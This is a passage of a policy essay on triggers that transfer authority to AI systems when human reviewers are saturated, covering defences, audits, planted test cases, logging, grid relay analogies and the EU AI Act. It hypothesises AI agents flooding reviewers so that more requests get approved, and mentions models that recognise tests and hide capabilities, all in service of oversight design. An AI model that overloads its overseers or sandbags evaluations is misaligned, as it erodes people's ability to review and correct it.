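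The defences involve paying for spare capacity. *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* proposes setting generators so that no line overloads immediately after a sudden change in demand. Route Fifty (2019) reports that protecting a model of New England's grid against a 9 per cent rise in demand might increase operating costs by about 6 per cent. In *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025) studied fast-acting batteries on a model of Great Britain's grid and found that the batteries' location relative to the attack matters.

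### AI agents as a source of saturation

An AI agent that needs approval both sends the requests and gains freedom to act when review weakens. Researchers have begun to treat this as a security problem. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists denial of service, which makes a system unavailable to the people who need it, as one class of attack on oversight. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that attackers may time their actions for periods when staff already have too many alerts.

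None of these works documents an agent that deliberately saturated its reviewers to gain authority. Turan's simulation shows that attackers could exploit a tired reviewer, but it assumes how quickly the reviewer tires. In the simulation, a gate that sent the reviewer fewer routine requests could withstand more pressure, though it still failed eventually.

A less deliberate version has already happened. Users of coding agents turned off approval checks to avoid the constant requests, which gave the agents more authority without any formal trigger. Nothing suggests that the agents asked often in order to gain authority, and their makers had designed them to ask.

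One hypothesis is that training could reward such behaviour. Developers train agents partly on whether they finish their tasks. Suppose an agent in training needs a reviewer's approval, its behaviour affects how busy the reviewer is, and a busy reviewer approves more. The agent would then finish more tasks when the reviewer was overloaded, and training could strengthen whatever behaviour had caused the overload. The agent would not need to plan this or represent the reviewer's workload.

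Reid and colleagues recommend keeping safety monitors' scores out of agents' training rewards, so that training does not encourage agents to evade the monitors. It makes sense to keep approvals out of the rewards too, but this would give only partial protection, because an agent with more approvals would also finish more tasks. It would be safer to ensure that agents gain nothing by overloading their reviewers. Reid and colleagues' load trigger limits the agents when reviewers are overloaded, so an agent that flooded its reviewers would tend to finish less.

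### Defences and what they cost

More staff or a different threshold would do little against a sudden flood. The table shows several changes applied to the example with 60 reviews an hour.

| Change | Extra requests needed in 15 minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | None |
| A sixth reviewer | 36 | One more salary |
| Twice as many reviewers | 48 | Reviewers are busy only 42% of the time |
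| Threshold raised from 30 to 60 | 63 | Requests can wait an hour before help comes |
| Threshold chosen at random from 20 to 40 | 23 to 43 | Staff cannot predict a handover |

#### Undisclosed and random thresholds

Anyone who watches the queue during a handover can learn a secret threshold. Choosing a new threshold at random each day prevents this, but a determined sender can keep sending requests until the machine takes over. In the example, 43 requests would always be enough, only ten more than before. Randomness is more useful against the magnet effect, but it makes handovers harder to practise and to explain afterwards, so it suits systems that can tolerate an unexpected handover.

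#### Independent measures

A trigger for giving an AI system more authority can require a second sign of saturation that whoever benefits from the change cannot easily alter. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes estimating security reviewers' capacity partly from data about their surroundings. The paper treats the link between those data and worse reviewing as a hypothesis to test. It also warns that the estimate must not disadvantage people whose normal capacity differs.

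An independent measure of saturation helps when the queue count is misleading, such as when the extra requests are duplicates that a reviewer can dismiss in a second. It does not help against a flood of genuine work, because reviewers really would slow down and make more errors. In that case, it is more useful to check how much of the work came from one source. A rule could require a manager's consent before the AI takes more authority if, say, one source sent more than a third of the last hour's requests. Real emergencies can also come from a single source, so the manager would have to be available quickly.

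#### Quotas and slowing the source

Reid and colleagues suggest capping how many subagents may run at once and how often they may call other software. They propose these caps to reduce the damage from subagents that keep running after their supervisor stops, but the caps would also limit how fast requests could accumulate. *Flow-by-Flow* concludes that work should not enter review faster than reviewers can handle it.

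Deciding what to leave out is difficult, because an AI model's mistakes would determine what people see, and having people choose would use up the time that the limit was meant to save. A numerical quota avoids both problems because ordinary software can count requests without judging them, but it treats urgent and trivial requests alike. Reserving places for urgent requests would help only if senders had some reason not to call everything urgent. Quotas also can't slow external events, such as incoming missiles.

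#### Safety caps

A safety cap limits what anyone can gain by setting off a trigger, though it does not make the trigger harder to set off. It is the most dependable of these defences because the limit holds whatever caused the saturation. It requires enough reviewers for the decisions above the cap, even during a flood.

Even if the risk of each decision is capped, harm can still build up over many small ones. If the machine may approve refunds of up to $20 without a person, 500 of them can total $10,000. The rule should therefore also limit the total that the machine may approve during one handover.

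#### Staffing duties

Quotas don't help when an employer hires too few reviewers, but extra staff help much more in this case than they do against a flood. In the example, five reviewers are busy 83 per cent of the time, and losing one would make the queue grow without limit. With six, the employer could lose one and still keep up.

Existing law only partly addresses this. *Flow-by-Flow* observes that the EU's AI Act and other guidance assume reviewers can scrutinise everything they approve, however much there is. American pipeline companies must check workload every year, which is closer to a staffing duty.

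A stronger rule would remove the employer's gain from understaffing. The AI system could take extra authority only while the number of reviewers on duty met a minimum based on how many cases had recently arrived. If the employer let staffing fall below that minimum, work would stop or slow down, and the lost business would give managers a reason to hire. Recalculating the minimum every month would account for ordinary growth in cases. The rule would need an exception for sudden absences and for work that cannot safely stop, and someone other than the employer would have to check how often the employer used it.

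## Testing and auditing a trigger

An employer that deliberately saturates its overseers by leaving jobs unfilled is unlikely to disclose it. An auditor has to find this in the records, along with more ordinary faults such as a badly chosen threshold. Auditing starts before the trigger can transfer any authority, while its mistakes are still harmless.

### Tests before use

Designers can simulate a surge by replaying a busy day's requests at a higher speed. On the moderation platform, the classifier decides posts below a safety cap of 0.30 during a handover, and the other 42 per cent still go to the five reviewers, who together clear six a minute. At ten new posts a minute, the reviewers receive 4.2 and the queue shrinks. At 15, they receive 6.3, so the queue keeps growing after the classifier takes over and the hand-back never happens. The limit is about 14 posts a minute, which a test on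 an ordinary day would not reveal.

The designer should repeat the simulation with a reviewer missing, with all the extra posts coming from one account, and with the load measurement switched off. A trigger that counts a missing reading as zero would never fire, so the software should alert a person when readings stop. FirstEnergy's alarm system gave no such alert when it failed in 2003. Simulated reviewers tire only if the designer programs them to, so some surges should be drills with real staff.

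The organisation can then run the trigger in shadow mode, in which people still make every decision while the software records when the trigger would have fired and what the AI system would have decided. A separate reviewer judges both sets of decisions without knowing who made them. This compares the AI system with saturated people on the same cases.

Shadow mode reveals little about the hand-back, because the machine doesn't take over any work and the queue keeps growing. It also doesn't test whether people will rush or flood the queue, since they have no reason to until the trigger takes effect. A clean result can also mislead, because a classifier that makes a serious error in 1 per cent of cases has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 cases without one.

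A shadow run in a quiet month also gives little evidence of how the machine will perform under harder conditions. The designer should therefore simulate a surge and include material the machine handles poorly, such as a new kind of post or a hostile input. The test should confirm that the machine's scope shrinks as its reliability falls.

Someone other than the developer should keep some of the test cases secret. The safety company Apollo Research did this when it attacked Claude Code's auto mode. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and held back another. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Because Anthropic had never seen these attacks, the improvement probably didn't come only from memorising examples. The new misses are a reason to rerun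 old tests after every change.

### What to log

The Singapore report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) lists auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) similarly ask for a continuous archive of a military system's actions, the order of its decisions and its operators' inputs. A trigger's log needs at least six entries for each handover. The examples are invented.

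| Entry | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Measured load | 51 posts waiting, averaged over two minutes | Whether the reading really crossed the threshold |
| Source of the load | 20 of the 51 from one account | Whether one party caused the surge |
| Threshold in force | Above 50 to take over, below 20 to hand back; last changed on 3 March | Whether someone moved it, and when |
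| Authority transferred | New posts scoring below 0.30 | Whether the machine stayed within its scope |
| Actions taken | 99 posts, each with its score, verdict and time | How often the machine was wrong |
| Hand-back | After 17 minutes, confirmed by the shift manager | Whether a person really resumed control |

The log should also record how many reviewers were scheduled and how many were working. For periods without a handover, it should include the reviewers' decisions and how long each one took, so that the auditor can compare them with the AI system's. Nobody who benefits from a handover should be able to edit the log.

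### The figures to compute

| Figure | Definition |
|---|---|
| False activations | Handovers that began while the overseers could still decide properly, as a share of all handovers |
| Missed activations | Periods of saturation in which the trigger did not fire, as a share of all periods of saturation |
| Time under machine authority | Minutes of handover as a share of all minutes in operation |
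| Harm rate | Harmful decisions per thousand, in and out of machine authority, on comparable cases |
| Time to hand-back | Minutes from the takeover until a person has authority again; both the average and the longest |
| Beneficiary's share of the load | Requests from whoever gains authority or money from the handover, as a share of all requests in the hour before it |

An auditor can't identify a false activation from the load reading, because the load crosses the threshold in every activation. The auditor has to recheck a sample of the decisions people made in the minutes before each handover to see whether they were still deciding well.

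Missed activations are harder to find because they leave no entry in the log. Suppose that in one month the trigger fired justifiably 30 times and stayed off for 1,000 quarter-hours. The auditor rechecks 100 of those quarter-hours and finds that the reviewers were saturated in four, which suggests about 40 in the whole month. If each justified handover counts as one quarter-hour, the trigger missed about 40 of 70 periods of saturation, or 57 per cent. Because this estimate rests on only four cases, the true share could be from about a quarter to three quarters, so the auditor should recheck more quarter-hours before concluding that the threshold is at fault.

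Raw harm rates can make a classifier look better than it is, because it handles only the easier posts. Suppose people who review everything get 2 per cent of posts below the cap wrong and 10 per cent of the harder posts above it, for an overall error rate of 5.4 per cent. The classifier handles only posts below the cap and gets 3 per cent wrong. Its overall rate is lower, even though it does worse than people on the posts they both handle. A fair test uses only posts below the cap and compares the classifier with reviewers who are already behind. If those reviewers' error rate on the easier posts rises to 6 per cent just before a handover, the classifier is the better choice.

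### Planted test cases

Dangerous requests may be too rare to show whether reviewers would notice one. An auditor can instead plant requests with a known right answer in the ordinary stream and record whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's study of Claude Code approvals used this method. Approving a planted request must have no effect. The software should also leave planted requests out of the queue count, because otherwise the audit could set off the trigger.

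To look for approval fatigue, the auditor plants some cases early in a session and others late. How many cases would it take to detect a decline like the one in Anthropic's study, from 17 per cent caught to 5? The usual standard accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference that does not exist, and asks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does, which statisticians call the power. Those choices supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the cases needed in each group:

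n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.17 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.95] / (0.17 − 0.05)² ≈ 103

The number rises quickly as the difference shrinks.

| Catch rate early | Catch rate late | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 5% | 103 |
| 90% | 80% | About 200 |
| 17% | 11% | About 520 |

Two groups of 103 make 206 cases. If five reviewers each get one planted case per shift, collecting them takes about 41 working days. A single reviewer would need most of a year, so this method suits a team much better than an individual. The formula also assumes independent cases, but each reviewer supplies about 41 of them, and one careless person could distort the result, so a cautious auditor would collect more. Before each shift, the auditor should choose at random whether the case comes early or late, so that both groups contain a similar mix of people.

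Planting one test case a shift adds almost nothing to reviewers' workload, but heavier testing can cause delays. If the auditor planted one case for every fifty real ones, reviewers who are busy 89 per cent of the time would be busy 91 per cent. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, that increase lengthens the average wait by more than a fifth. Planting fewer cases during surges would avoid this, but surges are when the auditor most needs the test results.

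Planted cases also become less useful once reviewers recognise them. Reviewers discuss cases with each other, and invented dangers often look invented. If one request in fifty is planted and one in a thousand is really dangerous, reviewers see twenty fakes for each real danger and may learn to spot the fakes. Their catch rate on planted cases then overstates how many real dangers they would catch. Building the cases from old mistakes, such as decisions the platform reversed on appeal, helps, as does retiring each case after a few uses. Managers should tell staff that planted cases exist, but not when they will appear. They should not punish people for missing them, because staff would then put their effort into detecting the test.

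The AI system may also recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, because such a model might hide its capabilities. A planted case that convinces only the human reviewers is therefore weak evidence of how the system behaves in real cases.

### Relay misoperations as a working model

North American grid companies routinely audit their automatic triggers. NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* requires this for most relays on the high-voltage grid. When a relay opens a breaker, the owner has 120 days to work out whether the protection system misoperated. Once the owner finds a cause, it has 60 days to write a plan for correcting it and to consider whether its other equipment has the same fault. The owner may instead declare that it cannot fix the problem, or that a fix would not make the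 grid more reliable, but it must explain why. It must keep dated evidence for at least 12 months.

A misoperation can be a failure to operate, a slow operation, or an operation when none was needed, so the rule covers both missed and false activations. A relay can also misoperate while following its settings if it doesn't serve its purpose. The relays that tripped overloaded lines in Ohio in 2003 followed their settings, but those trips would probably count as misoperations because the lines had no fault. Auditors of other triggers should likewise ask whether the handover was needed, because a trigger can work exactly as its designers set it and still have a badly chosen threshold.

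NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) and two later regional reports give recent rates:

| Area and period | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All regions, 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| All regions, 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |
| Midwest, 2024 | 3,107 | 191 | 6.1% |
| West, last quarter of 2025 | 1,223 | 53 | 4.3% |

In *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, Bernhagen expected a similar rate in the Midwest for 2025. Staff there had met with the companies responsible for about 80 per cent of the region's misoperations.

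These rates can mislead in two ways that would also affect a trigger for an AI system. In the Northeast, the rate rose from 8.3 per cent in 2023 to 12.3 per cent in 2024. Misoperations did increase, but the rate also rose because relays operated less often, probably thanks to better weather and better-kept lines. If relays had operated as often as in 2023, the rate would have been 10.9 per cent. A single rate can also hide the worst failures. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026), which covers the western grid, rated its 4.3 per cent as favourable in a quarter with six failures to trip or slow trips, which are more serious than unnecessary trips and were more frequent than usual. An auditor should report false and missed activations separately, with the counts beside the percentages.

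Companies' misoperation reports can also stay wrong or incomplete after review. ReliabilityFirst is one of NERC's six regional bodies, and its *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) describes how engineers review the reports every quarter and send back comments. Companies often choose not to correct their reports, or forget to update them after finding the cause. Over five years, 17 per cent of the region's misoperations were listed with "unknown" or "other" causes. NERC gives an unexplained misoperation a higher risk score because it may happen again. Annual misoperations in the region fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024, and ReliabilityFirst believes the reviews helped, though owners were also updating old designs. NERC (2026) planned to add an annual report with in-depth studies of individual events by the end of 2026.

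A 120-day deadline would be far too long for the moderation platform. With a handover every 24 minutes, the trigger would fire 7,200 times before the first review was due. Even on the grid, equipment that misoperated again before it was repaired contributed to the Northeast's increase. A platform should review a random sample of handovers every week. If a handover does serious harm, the platform should suspend the trigger until someone has explained what happened.

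### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires some logging and oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help run the electricity supply. The Act excludes military systems and doesn't list content moderation or coding agents as high-risk as such, so these requirements would not apply to most of the triggers described so far.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
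|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system | The system can automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | The provider | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it |
| 26 | The deployer, who uses the system | Overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support; the deployer follows the provider's instructions and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |

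The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* puts the delay at 16 months for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 12 months for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products.

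Suppose an employer's AI system ranks job applicants for recruiters, and starts rejecting the weakest on its own whenever 500 applications are waiting. This saturation trigger is not automatically unlawful under the EU AI Act, because Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, though EU data-protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. But Article 14 does require effective oversight, and if the only people who can override a rejection are the recruiters who have already fallen behind, they have no time to do it. The employer's case would be much stronger if a manager with no queue of their own watched the handover and could stop it, and if recruiters could reopen any rejection afterwards. The provider's instructions would also have to allow for the trigger, because Article 26 obliges the employer to follow them.

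Article 14 is stricter for some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The Act makes no exception for a long queue, so a trigger could not lawfully skip the check for that reason.

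The Act covers staffing in much less detail. Article 12 does not list workload or the number of reviewers on duty among the things to record, so a company could keep every required log and an auditor still couldn't tell why the queue grew. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis by Laux and Ruschemeier, finds that the Act makes providers help overseers stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, but that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and working context cause the problem. Warning reviewers about this tendency does little when they have too many cases to clear.

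An auditor could argue that "necessary support" in Article 26 includes enough colleagues. But the article, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. That freedom covers how a company carries out oversight, so it shouldn't excuse oversight that fails for lack of people. Still, the article sets no minimum staffing level, and a company could defend almost any level that had not yet led to visible harm.

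### Unable to decide, or too few?

The hardest question for an auditor is whether the overseers were unable to decide or their employer had assigned too few of them. This is easy to answer for some deadline triggers. When grid frequency falls, for example, customers may have to be disconnected within half a second, which no number of extra operators could do. With a load trigger, however, more people would nearly always have helped.

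The log allows a partial answer. An auditor can replay the recorded arrivals with a different number of reviewers and see which handovers disappear. On the moderation platform, with a steady ten posts a minute, the replay gives these results:

| Reviewers on duty | Share of time under machine authority |
|---|---|
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 7 | 28% |
| 8 | 7% |
| 9 | None |

If the rota called for six reviewers and only five came to work, the difference between 69 and 48 per cent is due to absence. The remaining 48 per cent is due to the size of the rota, since arrivals never rose above their normal rate. With real records, some handovers would remain even with nine reviewers, and a surge would explain those. The auditor should also replay the log without duplicates and irrelevant alarms, because there may have been enough reviewers on duty but too much needless work.

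The replay can't show how many reviewers the platform should have. Its managers may reply that they never meant people to check every post and that nine salaries would be a waste. That position is defensible, but it makes the classifier's authority over low-risk posts a permanent policy. The managers should justify that policy by the classifier's error rate and stop calling it an emergency measure.

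Evidence of the managers' intent is more likely to be in budgets, vacancy lists and emails than in the trigger's log. If reviewers asked for more staff in March, the company refused, and the handovers began in April, the auditor has good reason to conclude that the company chose to let them become saturated. An auditor who is allowed to inspect only the software won't see those requests.
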